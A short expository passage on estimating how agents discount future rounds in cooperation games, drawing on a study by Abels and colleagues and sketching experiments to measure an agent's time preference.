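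Discounting is also hard to infer from behaviour, as the same study illustrates. An agent that contributes nothing to a common fund might not care about its partner, might discount the later rounds in which cooperation would be repaid, or might not have thought about those rounds at all. Abels and colleagues note that these explanations can substitute for one another, so they estimate them together instead of assuming that the agent plans perfectly. Their statistical model includes a discount factor δ for later rounds, the chance that the agent looks only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat its last move, and random errors.

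The prior for δ also leans towards patience. It has a mean of 0.8 and is highest near 1, so an estimate close to 1 would mean little unless the choices strongly supported it. δ applies per round, in games of one to five rounds with no calendar time, so it implies no yearly discount rate.

Abels and colleagues found that behaviour predicted behaviour better than questionnaires did. Models they fitted to one game could still partly predict play in others with different rules. A study of time preference could copy this design by fitting an agent's discounting in one long task, then predicting how much it would invest in another with a later pay-off. The hardest part would be making the delays real to the agent. An experiment could run an agent for months and let it choose between using computing time now and having more of it later, but this would measure discounting only over months and would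 again mix opportunity cost with patience.
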